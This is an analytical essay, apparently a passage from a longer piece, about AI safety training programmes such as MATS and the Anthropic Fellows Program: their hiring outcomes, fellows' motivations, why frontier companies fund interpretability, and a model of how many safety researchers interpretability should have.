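The newest figure from MATS, 75%, is lower than the 80% that MATS (2026) gave in June, but it includes an extra year of graduates. If 80% still holds for the older alumni, the share of 2025 graduates working in the field must be below 75%. Some of them may still be finishing degrees or looking for jobs, and the field may also have had trouble absorbing larger cohorts. Kidd's figures suggest some strain of this kind, since applications from would-be fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of researchers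 working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold.

Richards reported for MATS that 49% of respondents to the 2024 survey were employed or interning in alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the shares among all alumni could be very different. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the first two groups would have made up 0.46 × 78%, or about 36%, of alumni. This is surely too pessimistic, but people whose careers are going well do tend to be more willing to answer surveys about them.

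These headline figures support the claim that MATS gets people into safety work. But none of them separates frontier developers from non-profits, universities and government, so they don't show how many of those people join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

### Whether interests lead to employers, or employers to interests

Before a career fair in the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows which organisations they most wanted to meet. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI came top. One commenter, who works in AI policy, found this striking and suspected that most of the fellows would do more good at government institutes, evaluators such as METR or new organisations.

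Only 23 of the 63 fellows answered, and the question was about which organisations should come to a fair. Someone might want to meet Anthropic out of curiosity, or because a famous company makes for a good event. MATS also chose the list of organisations. After a Microsoft employee remarked on the company's absence from the results, MATS staff replied that they had probably forgotten to include it.

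MATS explained fellows' preference for frontier developers by their research interests. Most fellows were working on topics for which these companies had some of the best teams in the world, and interpretability was the largest of these topics, with 44% of the research. Fellows wanted to continue this work, which drew them to the companies. MATS had the impression that they thought well of careers at evaluators and government institutes, but didn't want to change subject to get them.

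The commenter suspected that people might want to work at the companies because they like the research there, and might also choose that research because they want to work at the companies. MATS itself partly determined its fellows' interests, since it chose the mentors and the mentors chose the fellows. The commenter contrasted MATS with the ERA fellowship, which had decided to give about two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. Fellows chosen this way would presumably have answered the same question differently.

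Nanda defended the fellows' preferences but noted that his job at DeepMind made him biased. He thought Anthropic's team was clearly a fantastic option for interpretability, DeepMind and OpenAI were decent ones, and there were few other places to do the work. He also said that some alignment research needs direct access to the most capable models, and that people early in their careers can learn more engineering at a company. He would have objected if the fellows had been joining capabilities teams.

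MATS also replied that it couldn't simply add more governance mentors. It had approached seven in summer 2023, and only one was interested. It later wrote to 25 more researchers in governance, policy and national security, and seven more expressed interest. By then it had four governance mentors lined up for the following summer. Its staff also suspected that pay, benefits and working conditions drew people to companies rather than to policy jobs that would do as much good.

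Both sides could be right about different stages. A fellow who has already spent months on interpretability has good reasons to look at Anthropic, whatever first brought them to the subject. The commenter's point applies earlier, when people decide what to study and MATS decides whom to admit. A survey at the end can't separate interest in interpretability from preference for an employer, because by then the two go together. MATS would need to ask applicants about both before they joined a stream, then ask again later to see which answer had changed.

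If fellows choose a research area first and then an employer to suit it, those who moved from interpretability to evaluations would also tend to move away from frontier developers, and a programme could influence both choices by changing its mix of mentors. If they start out wanting to work at a particular company, the same change might just produce applicants who study evaluations in order to join that company's evaluations team.

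### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic runs its own fellowship, so fellows train with a company that could later hire them. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described a pilot starting in March 2025, in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months on safety research with Anthropic mentors. The company particularly wanted mid-career technical people who were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. It hoped each fellow would write a paper as first or joint first author.

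The programme has changed a good deal since then. It now lasts four months and pays fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, about three times the MATS stipend, though they have to find their own housing. They also get about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows are not Anthropic employees and mostly use openly available models and public interfaces, so they can get to know Anthropic's researchers quite well without seeing much of how the company builds Claude.

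Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built open-source tools for drawing attribution graphs, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. These graphs partly reconstruct the steps a model took to reach an answer. Each node is a feature, a pattern of activity that seems to stand for some concept, and the links show which features influenced which others. Users can change the value of a feature and check whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the graph. Anyone can now do this on the supported models, so newcomers to the field could use the tools for a first project.

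Anthropic has published several figures on what happens to its fellows, but only its current programme page gives the share it later hired. In an advertisement with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. By the middle of the year, it was giving the offer rate as 25 to 50%. According to the current page, over 35% of fellows in past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. The page also reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from the fellowship.

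The offer rate and the conversion rate fit together if

conversion rate = share who get an offer × share of those who accept

SignalFire's article put Anthropic's acceptance rate for technical jobs at 88%. If 40% of fellows get offers and accept at that rate, the conversion rate is 0.40 × 0.88, or about 35%. The close match is partly luck because the two inputs cover different people, but it suggests that the published numbers are consistent. The fall in papers from 80% to 65% may also matter less than it seems, since recent fellows have had less time to publish.

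If most of the 200 have finished, a rate of 35% comes to about 70 people in less than two years. That is a large number in a field with roughly 600 full-time technical safety researchers, and about ten times as many as had joined all frontier developers combined through Nanda's mentoring by 2025. The fellowship must now be one of the best ways to get a safety job at Anthropic.

The programme did not necessarily cause 70 people to join. Anthropic looks for fellows who "would be interested in a full-time role" at the company, so people who would never work there have less reason to apply. Some fellows might have got a job there through an ordinary application. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare its fellows with similar applicants it narrowly turned down, and see how many of those it hired later.

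The fellowship also now covers more than safety. By mid-2026 it had five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. By 1 September, the economics and societal impacts track had become a fellowship at the Anthropic Institute focused on economics and policy, according to USC Viterbi's careers notice *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

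Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. The tasks and their scoring rules are called environments. Fellows on the reinforcement learning track may build environments for safety-related tasks. According to Anthropic, they may also build environments to improve Claude's capabilities in the field they know best. Constellation, which runs a shared AI safety office in Berkeley, supports the safety and security fellows there, while Anthropic supports fellows on what it calls "capabilities-focused projects".

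Everyone in that round used the same application form. Anthropic asked candidates which tracks they preferred but considered them for all tracks by default, so someone who first heard of the fellowship through an interpretability paper could have been considered for capabilities work. Anthropic planned to separate the two kinds of application. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning* is a separate advertisement for the two engineering tracks in the cohort that starts in January 2027. The 35% who joined to work on safety can't be used to predict what fellows on those tracks will do.

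### Whether these routes select for motivation

If interpretability draws people to frontier developers, it matters whether they come because they are worried about AI or because the work is interesting and the pay is good. Nanda summarises what he values in an application as clear writing, good taste, technical skill, truth-seeking, scepticism and pragmatism. These are sensible criteria for a researcher, but someone with no concern about AI risk could meet them all.

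Anthropic does ask about motivation, but its criteria differ by track. For the safety track, Anthropic (2026) suggested that people might be a particularly good fit if they wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The January advertisement had applied this criterion to everyone, when the whole programme was about safety. The criterion that now covers all the tracks is a milder wish to make AI "safe and beneficial for society as a whole", which few applicants would deny having.

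In its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked mentors to rate their fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk out of 10. A 5 meant the fellow was partly motivated by reducing AI risk, but might switch focus entirely if it became too inconvenient. The median rating was 8, and 85% of fellows got 6 or more. MATS found this very encouraging.

The ratings look less even when split by the mentor's employer. Of the fellows who got 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a frontier developer, compared with 27% of those who got 6 or higher. The numbers behind these percentages must be small. Mentors evaluated 56 fellows that winter, and if the ratings cover all of them, the percentages fit the following counts:

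| | Rated 5 or lower | Rated 6 or higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor at a frontier developer | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Mentor elsewhere | 3 | 35 | 38 |

On these counts, 28% of the fellows with frontier mentors got a low rating, compared with 8% of the others. This is a big difference, but it depends on eight people. If the mentor's employer had no effect on ratings, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 6% of the time.

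To explain this result, MATS suggested that mentors at frontier developers might be stricter judges, that they might have had more fellows with weak motivation, or, most likely, both. A critic thought the second explanation much more plausible. The critic had already objected to using these mentors as judges, because fellows might be choosing the companies for prestige and career reasons, and the mentors had taken those same jobs. The critic thought such mentors cared about doing good, but that their jobs depended on not believing that the work was harmful.

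The true gap between the two groups of fellows would be wider than the ratings show if frontier mentors were too generous, and narrower if they were stricter, as MATS suggested. Raters who didn't know where each fellow's mentor worked could have helped to settle this. But they would still have been judging what fellows said and did during a fellowship, when being committed to safety requires very little sacrifice.

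The pay people would accept is another rough test. MATS asked earlier alumni for the lowest stipend for which they would have taken part. The average was $2,160 a month, when MATS was about to pay $4,800, and 35% said they would have taken part without a stipend. In the wage model, this looks like a high *b*. But a fellowship also improves a person's future pay, so an ambitious person with no interest in safety might accept a low stipend too. MATS also could only ask people who had taken part and already knew how it had turned out.

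The argument about motivation resumed in late 2025, this time over what fellows know. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that the bar for admission had risen with every programme. This astonished a critic who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, whose Berkeley campus MATS had used. The critic thought the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that by the end of a programme half the fellows "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all".

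Kidd replied that, in his experience, this was wrong. Measures of technical ability, such as coding scores and mentors' ratings, had consistently gone up. He agreed that fellows now spent much more time on experiments and less on reading about AI strategy than three years before, but he thought this was good, because most mentors wanted people who could carry out research well and strategy workshops had never been very popular. In the winter 2023–24 programme, the typical fellow went to four of the seven strategy discussions, and about half the fellows would have preferred fewer.

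The falling acceptance rate is consistent with both views. A more selective programme admits people who are better at whatever it selects for, and the critic's complaint was that MATS had come to select for machine learning skill. A rise in mentors' ratings is also consistent with both views if more of the mentors are looking mainly for that skill.

The best evidence is the impression of one person who was a fellow in both 2023 and 2025. Some people they met in the 2025 group seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned. In a poll they ran, a significant minority had ordered a forthcoming book on the danger by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject. They guessed that the quality of fellows had fallen a little, although the 2023 group also had more very weak people.

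Another commenter attributed the change to a limited supply of people who had been interested in AI safety for years and had been waiting for something like MATS to exist. The first cohorts drew on this group, and most of its members have now been through the programme. To keep growing, the programme has to recruit people who came to the subject recently, some of whom will have been drawn by interpretability.

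One MATS mentor wasn't convinced that concern about existential risk is a good test for technical researchers, and preferred people who badly want to understand how intelligence works. The mentor complained that few fellows seemed to have that motive either, because a short programme rewards quick projects that look good on a CV. The critic from Lightcone partly agreed and could imagine being excited about a programme built around that curiosity, but still wanted their own organisation to hire people who believed in its mission.

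## Whether companies fund interpretability in order to hire

Frontier developers use interpretability to recruit. Over a third of Anthropic's past fellows now work there, and Google DeepMind lets Nanda mentor people it may later hire. This doesn't show that companies fund the research in order to hire, because they could also recruit through research they would have paid for anyway.

### Possible reasons for paying

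A company might fund interpretability because its leaders worry about dangerous AI, find the science interesting, or want to use the results in its products. It might also hope that the research will earn regulators' trust or attract good researchers. Since all of these can be true at once, it helps to ask the narrower question of whether the company would still pay for the research if it did nothing for hiring.

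Suppose one more interpretability researcher costs the company *c* a year. The researcher's work is worth *r* to the company through recruitment, and *v* for every other reason combined. The company gains from employing the researcher if

*v* + *r* ≥ *c*

and recruitment makes the difference only if *v* on its own is less than *c*.

Suppose *c* is $1 million and *r* is $200,000. The first few researchers on the team might be worth $3 million each for other reasons, so the company would employ them even if they didn't help with hiring. The thirtieth might be worth only $900,000 for other reasons, so the company would employ that person only because of the benefit to recruitment. Recruitment could therefore explain why a team has thirty people rather than twenty-five, but not why the team exists.

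Interpretability research could cover its cost through recruitment even if it saved the company only a little on each employee. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff at more than 5,000. Its interpretability team had about 25 people in mid-2025, and at a hypothetical $1 million each they would cost $25 million a year. The company would recover that amount if the research let it pay the average employee $5,000 a year less, which isn't much in an industry where many salaries run to hundreds of thousands. Hiring could therefore be a sensible business reason to fund the team, whether or not anyone at Anthropic has thought of it that way.

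Each reason would lead a company to behave a little differently:

| Reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about safety | The company delays or changes a model because of what researchers find inside it | It funds whatever gets attention, useful or not |
| Leaders' scientific interest | The team shrinks when a particular leader leaves | The team keeps growing under leaders who don't care about the science |
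| Use in products | The company keeps its best methods secret | For years it publishes methods that it doesn't use itself |
| Reputation with regulators | Funding rises when new laws look likely | Funding stays the same when the threat of regulation fades |
| Recruitment | The company takes on more juniors than the team needs | It goes on paying for the research during a hiring freeze |

Publishing interpretability research is limited evidence of why a company funds it. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei shares Anthropic's safety research openly, including its interpretability work, and sees it as a public good. But a company that wanted to impress regulators or attract applicants would publish too. Most of the tests in the table require information about budgets and internal discussions that outsiders can't see, so people have mostly argued from incentives.

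### The rocket analogy

In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 post on the discussion site LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer plex recalls being surprised that the United States spent 4.4% of its federal budget on the space race at its peak, until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes very similar technology to landing one on a Soviet city. Plex wonders how much more enthusiastic the Apollo scientists were because they could think of their work as a great scientific endeavour.

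Interpretability researchers may be in a similar position, according to plex. They believe they are working to save the world. But a company that can see inside its models might find inefficiencies and get better at judging which changes improve them. It would then have a commercial reason to pay for the research, and the researchers would be speeding up development of the systems they fear. The post advises them to ask "Who will cite my work?" rather than whether they can imagine someone using it for good.

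In this form, the analogy is mainly about product use. It relates to hiring only where plex complains that many training programmes prepare people for prestigious, well-paid jobs and treat this as a sign of progress on reducing risk.

Some readers objected to the history. One, who disclaimed any expertise, replied that less than half of Apollo's budget went on launch vehicles. NASA spent a similar amount on spacecraft, which are little use for delivering nuclear weapons. NASA also tended to adapt its launch vehicles from military designs, so much of the technology moved from the missiles to the moon programme. The commenter guessed that the armed forces benefited more indirectly, for example because NASA's orders gave contractors steadier work and helped to cover their overheads.

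Another reader thought this understated the importance of satellites, some of which proved very useful to the military. Spacesuits and life support didn't, but that would have been hard to foresee in the 1960s. A defender of the analogy accepted that most of NASA's work probably had no direct use in war, but doubted that the agency would have received nearly as much money without the military overlap.

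Another commenter argued that Apollo's main aim was to show neutral countries that the American system was superior. If so, Apollo is a better parallel for recruitment than for product use, because a striking interpretability paper can attract applicants without improving any product, much as the moon landings could win over other countries without improving any missile.

The evidence about interpretability itself was also in dispute. plex quoted the developers of Hyena, who said that tests from mechanistic interpretability had helped inform its design. Hyena is a network design meant to process long texts with less computation. The standard design compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the computation, while Hyena's computation grows more slowly.

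One commenter hadn't looked closely at Hyena but thought that a paper introducing a technique was poor evidence that the technique was any good. They didn't think anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that wouldn't have happened otherwise. A second commenter was willing to bet against this, because Olah's work had influenced how a huge number of people think about neural networks. This commenter compared his work to a good linear algebra textbook, which surely helps machine learning researchers even though no one can point to a particular result that came from it.

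The sceptic answered that commercial incentives usually produce too little of anything whose benefits are large but spread out. This is a good reply to the claim about motives, though not to the claim about effects. Olah's papers may well have helped capabilities researchers everywhere, but a company doesn't get far ahead of its rivals by funding research that helps them too.

The sceptic had a more mundane explanation for what companies fund. Before a line of research has produced big gains, funding depends a lot on what happens to appeal to research leaders and whether a good researcher is free and keen to do it. The sceptic thought company leaders find interpretability far more appealing than abstract philosophy, but far less appealing than training models on people's ratings of their answers. That difference weakens the analogy between interpretability and research on making models obedient.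 A chatbot has to do what its users ask to sell, so obedience research has an obvious commercial case, while the commercial case for interpretability was still largely a guess.

### The argument over training engineers

One commenter, here called the critic, proposed hiring as a different commercial incentive. They argued that mechanistic interpretability does more than any other kind of alignment research to train people as standard machine learning engineers, who can then work towards a company's commercial goals. They were also confident that this attracts a fair number of young researchers.

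The person who replied was sympathetic to the idea that much of the safety work in AI companies happens for commercial reasons and does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. But they doubted that interpretability got much extra money because of its direct commercial uses. They asked whether the critic meant that Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid for interpretability to train employees who would be commercially useful later, or that individuals took it up to learn skills they could use elsewhere, including in well-paid jobs. The first seemed doubtful to them. They thought the second was likely, but pointed out that it was a very different argument.

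Interpretability research can help a company hire even if the company doesn't fund it for that reason. If thousands of students learn interpretability to improve their CVs, a company that funds it purely for safety will still receive many applications from capable engineers.

The critic stood by both claims and thought the companies seemed keen to sponsor internships, junior posts and interpretability streams at MATS. The critic gave three reasons: these positions fit the way the companies already hire, company staff know how to evaluate this kind of work, and the companies think these recruits are more likely than other safety researchers to end up working on capabilities.

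The respondent doubted that any support Google DeepMind gave Nanda's stream was motivated by hiring for capabilities, and was certain that the company didn't fund it directly for that purpose. They also doubted that anyone hiring for the company's interpretability teams was thinking about later conversions. They allowed that such thinking might win the safety team as a whole a little more support, but thought this would mostly be a mistake by the company. They found it plausible that conversion was an explicit motive for Anthropic to take interns and junior staff into its interpretability team.

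The critic then conceded that Nanda seemed to have an unusual amount of freedom. But they remained confident that DeepMind would be much less happy for its staff to spend time mentoring if the results earned less respect from machine learning researchers or didn't show engineering ability.

That final claim is weaker than the one the critic started with, and easier to believe. A manager may approve of mentoring because the papers are good and the fellows are obviously competent, with no plan to move anyone to another team. Such a manager still favours safety topics that resemble mainstream machine learning, because it is harder to tell whether a fellow working on the theory of oversight is any good. This preference is relevant to the worry about allocation even if nobody at the company has thought about capabilities.

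Neither side offered hiring data, and the little that has come out since mostly favours the doubter. Nanda's seven former fellows at frontier developers were all still doing interpretability in 2025, though some may move later. Olah was also looking for experienced infrastructure engineers to work on interpretability, which fits badly with the idea that the field is a training ground. Anthropic's fellowship now has separate engineering tracks, so the company can train people for capabilities work without sending them through interpretability. The critic could reply that, for at least one round, Anthropic considered every applicant for every track by default.

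When one reader attributed interpretability's popularity to its clean, accessible projects, plex, who drew the analogy, replied that this and the critic's point about training could easily be the main cause. In a later review of the post, plex mostly stood by its central claim, that interpretability isn't enough to save the world and could do a lot for capabilities. But plex acknowledged that the commenters had found other explanations for the field's dominance, including job training and how easily companies can judge the work.

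### The companies' own accounts

Nolan points out that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that the company had invested in interpretability very early and that the work had no commercial value, though he immediately began to qualify this. He also mentioned that Olah is one of Anthropic's seven co-founders.

This is decent evidence against product use as the original reason. It is less helpful on recruitment, because Amodei was offering the investment as proof that Anthropic meant what it said about safety. Research that makes no money is more convincing proof, since a company that cared only about profit wouldn't do it. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so the company had people to convince from the beginning. But these employees would presumably have wanted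 to do safety research anyway, and with Olah among the founders, it would have been strange for the company not to do interpretability.

Companies' reasons for funding interpretability may also have changed. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes a loop in which the company does safety research, applies it to its products and feeds what it learns back into the research. Google DeepMind has Conmy's group for much the same purpose. Use in products is a much better explanation for why a company has an interpretability team in 2026 than it was in 2021.

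An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company wants "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". AI companies compete for researchers as well as customers, so recruitment could be part of this plan. If safety research attracts good people to Anthropic, its rivals have to do more of it to keep up, and the industry becomes a little safer. On this account, hiring and reducing risk would be compatible reasons to fund interpretability. One critic of Anthropic's leadership argues, less charitably, that the company has to appear faithful to its employees' values because it wants to keep its staff.

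Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October filing to go public, is an unusual source because a company can be held liable for what it tells investors in such a document. At the front, Anthropic connects its legal form to its commitment to safety. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

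Anthropic's IPO filing complicates the idea that safety work is a way to please regulators. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its public positions on safety could make it a political target. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a more specific warning, that regulators have used the company's disclosures as grounds for examining it more closely than less open competitors.

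But a list of risks is supposed to leave out the benefits, and these warnings are about disclosure and advocacy in general rather than interpretability. Lansing thinks talking loudly about the dangers is also good publicity, because it makes the company seem trustworthy to a suspicious public.

Anthropic's S-1 filing may be limited evidence on hiring, whatever it contains. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the filing, devotes a section to the company's dependence on its people. It also concludes that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors are the audience most likely to welcome a business reason for safety research. If Anthropic told them that such research helps it hire, that would show that it has noticed the benefit, but not that it would stop the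 research without it.

### How much the intention matters

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. He resigned in September over safety concerns, and in November he spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. He has still described the safety work there as sincere, though hard to protect while competitors keep advancing. If he is right, the company did not have to fake its safety work to attract him. Sincere research may recruit better than research done for show, because the people a company most wants to hire are good at telling the two apart.

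The effect can also grow without anyone thinking of recruitment as a reason for the research. A company with interesting research gets better applicants, its managers notice that the team is doing well, and they approve a larger budget the following year.

A company's intention matters less to the worry about employers than the argument on LessWrong might suggest. If someone joins for interpretability and later works on capabilities, the consequences are the same whether their manager wanted the move or regretted it. An applicant would learn more from finding out what previous recruits are doing now than from guessing the chief executive's motives.

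Intention matters more to the charge of safety-washing, which is that a company uses safety work to look more responsible than it is. It also matters for predicting what a company will do if its reasons for funding the research no longer all support it, which may happen fairly soon. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. If the company needs far fewer human researchers, attracting them will be worth much less to it, while understanding its models will be worth at least as much as it is now. A company that funded interpretability mainly to recruit would then have little reason to continue.

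## Whether interpretability takes too large a share of safety researchers

Interpretability may be taking too many people from other safety research, whatever companies' reasons for funding it. To judge whether it is, we need to know what fraction of AI safety researchers work on interpretability and what that fraction should be. Several people have estimated the actual fraction. Nobody can measure the ideal one, but we can use a simple model to work out what someone would have to believe to call the actual fraction too high.

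### How MATS cut interpretability's share

The best early figures come from MATS. In its winter 2023–24 programme, 44% of fellows' research was on interpretability, compared with 18% on evaluations and demonstrations and 17% on oversight and control. (Control researchers design safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get round them.) Interpretability took up the whole first day of the fellows' two-day symposium. It featured in 52% of their talks, and mechanistic interpretability in particular featured in 37%.

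The 44% figure is for the fellows' research, while the other two are for talks. A talk can feature interpretability even if the project is mainly about something else, which may be why the 52% figure is higher. The 37% figure is lower because it excludes other kinds of interpretability.

One mentor had a large effect on these numbers. Nanda had 10 fellows that winter, far more than most mentors. If 44% of the 63 fellows worked on interpretability, that is about 28 people, and more than a third of them were probably his. If he had taken four fellows instead of ten, the share would have been about 39%.

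MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented. It had about 60 fellows and estimated that the safety field had roughly 500 technical researchers, so backing too many mentors of one kind could steer the field by accident. It also tried to favour mentors who would struggle to find junior researchers without its help, and mentors in a popular subject have less trouble finding them.

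For summer 2024, MATS planned to reduce interpretability to 35% of fellows' research. It had said it wanted more work on evaluations, oversight and control, but the plan raised only oversight and control, to 27%, and slightly lowered evaluations, to 17%. One mentor counted about 8 of 23 mentors in mechanistic interpretability in the winter (35%) and 11 of 39 in the summer (28%).

MATS deliberately cut interpretability's share again for winter 2025. That round, 87 would-be mentors asked for 223 fellows, and the programme had room for about 80. Twelve outside advisers rated the mentors, and MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10. It chose among those between 5 and 7 partly to make the research more varied. Relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied got in.

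In 2024, MATS applicants were more interested in interpretability than in any other subject, and MATS was working against that preference. Interpretability has since lost its lead, at least on one measure. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, a MATS analysis of applications for summer 2026, groups the empirical research streams by topic. Of the applicants who got as far as choosing streams, 604 applied to at least one in interpretability, compared with 699 for evaluations of dangerous capabilities and 627 for control and oversight. Applicants could apply to as many streams as they liked, so these numbers don't show which topic they most wanted.

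Interpretability was the hardest of the three subjects to get into. Its mentors listed 6.8% of their applicants as people they would accept, compared with 8.6% for evaluations and 9.4% for control and oversight. If many of the applicants they turned away went into the other two subjects, interpretability's popularity may have helped supply those subjects with researchers.

### Shares in 2025 and 2026

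MATS is one programme, and its choices can't show what the whole field is doing. Three wider counts give a better idea:

- *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the research group Arb, sorts about 800 papers and posts by research topic.
- *How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. It identifies 2,328 of them as safety papers.
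- *A genealogy of AI safety* collects grants for safety work and uses keyword searches to count preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before formal publication.

| Measure | Period | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| MATS empirical streams, leaving out Nanda's | Summer 2026 | 24% |
| Full-time technical safety staff | 2025 | about 20% |
| Papers and posts in Arb's review | 2025 | 26% |
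| Safety papers at three conferences | 2019 to mid-2026 | 28% |
| Safety preprints | 2025 | 17% |
| Grants with a known topic | 2005 to mid-2026 | 0.2% |

Apart from the grants, these shares are well below the 44% at MATS in early 2024. That doesn't prove the field's share has fallen, because MATS may never have been typical.

The staff figure comes from the count of about 120 people at interpretability organisations among some 600 in technical safety. Roughly 500 more people do governance, advocacy and other non-technical safety work. Counting them as part of the field would lower the share to about 11%.

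Interpretability's share depends just as much on how the field is defined. Arb counts everything that involves looking inside a model, including research that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. By that definition, interpretability accounts for 202 of about 770 papers and posts, excluding those Arb lists by company. Reverse engineering and sparse coding (the work on sparse autoencoders), the two topics closest to the original idea of the field, account for only 77, or 10%. Evaluations, which include attempts to make models misbehave, account for 183, nearly as many as interpretability in the broad sense.

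Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the website for Arb's data, also estimates how many people work on each topic. The interpretability estimates add up to between 384 and 934 full-time staff, which is inconsistent with a total field of 600. One reason is probably double counting, since Nanda, for example, is listed under several topics. Arb also guesses that companies have more than 500 people training models to behave well, and a count of safety organisations would miss most of them. If they count as safety researchers, interpretability's share is smaller than in the table.

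The conference figure overstates the share of subjects that academics like, because people who work on control seem to publish mostly outside the big conferences. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers (0.4%) were about control, compared with about 3% of the work in Arb's review. The figure is also becoming less informative about the people the allocation worry concerns. In 2026 only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. Many of the other authors may be academics who find the subject interesting and would never have considered a job in evaluations or governance.

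Interpretability preprints rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. They made up about 20% of all safety preprints in 2021, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. These percentages are rough because the interpretability and safety counts come from separate searches, but interpretability seems to have grown with the rest of the field rather than by displacing other work.

*A genealogy of AI safety* found $1.04 million in grants specifically for interpretability, and concluded that scientific attention to the subject was about 37 times what this funding would predict. The grant figure is so low because it leaves out what companies spend on their own research. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, Anthropic would spend $1.04 million on a team of 25 in about two weeks. Investors have also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company. It is more informative to compare the grant figure with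 funding for evaluations, which received about $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025 and most of it from governments. Grant-makers are not pushing people towards interpretability, and they already fund one of the main alternatives.

### A model of the ideal share

Suppose safety research has several areas, and *n*ᵢ people work in area *i*. Each area has a weight *a*ᵢ, which reflects both how important it is and how much progress people can make in it. The total value of the research is

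*V* = *a*₁ log *n*₁ + *a*₂ log *n*₂ + … + *a*ₖ log *n*ₖ

Because of the logarithm, one more person in area *i* adds about *a*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ, so doubling the number of people there halves what the next recruit adds.

If one more person would add more in evaluations than in interpretability, someone should move. The best arrangement is the one in which *a*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ is the same everywhere, and that happens when

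*n*ᵢ / (total researchers) = *a*ᵢ / (sum of all the weights)

An area's ideal share of researchers is therefore its share of the weight. A 44% share is right only if interpretability has 44% of the weight, which would make it almost as valuable as all the other areas combined. Few people would say that, and a share of about a quarter is much easier to believe.

The model also shows how much a wrong share costs. If the weights add up to one and *s*ᵢ is each area's actual share, the value lost is

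*L* = the sum of *a*ᵢ log(*a*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ) over all areas

An ideally arranged field could produce the same value with a fraction *e*^(−*L*) of the people. The next table gives the loss as a percentage of the workforce, assuming people outside interpretability are divided optimally among the other areas.

| Interpretability's true weight | Loss at a 44% share | Loss at a 26% share |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5% | almost none |
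| 15% | 18% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 33% | 14% |

In a field of 600 people, a 3.5% loss is like losing 21 of them, which is worth avoiding but isn't a crisis. At today's share, the loss would be very serious only if interpretability were worth very little. If its weight were 5%, for example, it would be like losing about 86 researchers.

These results depend on how quickly returns fall. If doubling the number of people in an area cuts the value of the next recruit to a quarter, instead of a half, then one more person adds *a*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ². The ideal shares are then proportional to the square roots of the weights, which spreads people more evenly across areas. With four other areas of equal weight, interpretability would need 71% of the weight to justify a 44% share, and 33% to justify 26%. Returns might fall this fast if newcomers mostly repeat each other's projects.

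They could also fall more slowly, because researchers in a large field share tools, teach one another and check one another's results. If doubling the number of people reduces the value of the next recruit by only about 30%, a weight of 31% is enough to justify a 44% share. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

The model also treats people as interchangeable, which they aren't. If a particular person would be *q*₁ times as productive as the average researcher in interpretability and *q*₂ times as productive in some other area, they should choose interpretability when

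*q*₁·*a*₁/*n*₁ > *q*₂·*a*₂/*n*₂

If interpretability has a weight of 15% and a 26% share of safety researchers, one more average researcher would add about twice as much in other safety work as in interpretability. Someone who is more than twice as good at interpretability as at other safety work should still choose it.

In its summer 2026 analysis, MATS tested which of the applicants' scores predicted that a mentor would want them. An applicant with a maths score one standard deviation higher had about 3.2 times the odds of a place on an interpretability mentor's list, after allowing for their other scores. The same difference in maths score raised the odds by only about 16% for control and oversight, and made almost no difference for evaluations. (MATS describes the effect for control as strongly negative in its written summary, but the estimate is slightly positive.) These results reflect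 what mentors look for, not how productive anyone turned out to be, but they suggest that a good interpretability applicant would not automatically be a good one for control.

### Arguments that the share is too large

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, went through the ways people hoped interpretability would reduce risk. He found most of them weak or thought other methods would do the same job better. He particularly doubted that researchers could catch a deceptive model by examining its internals. He also thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work.

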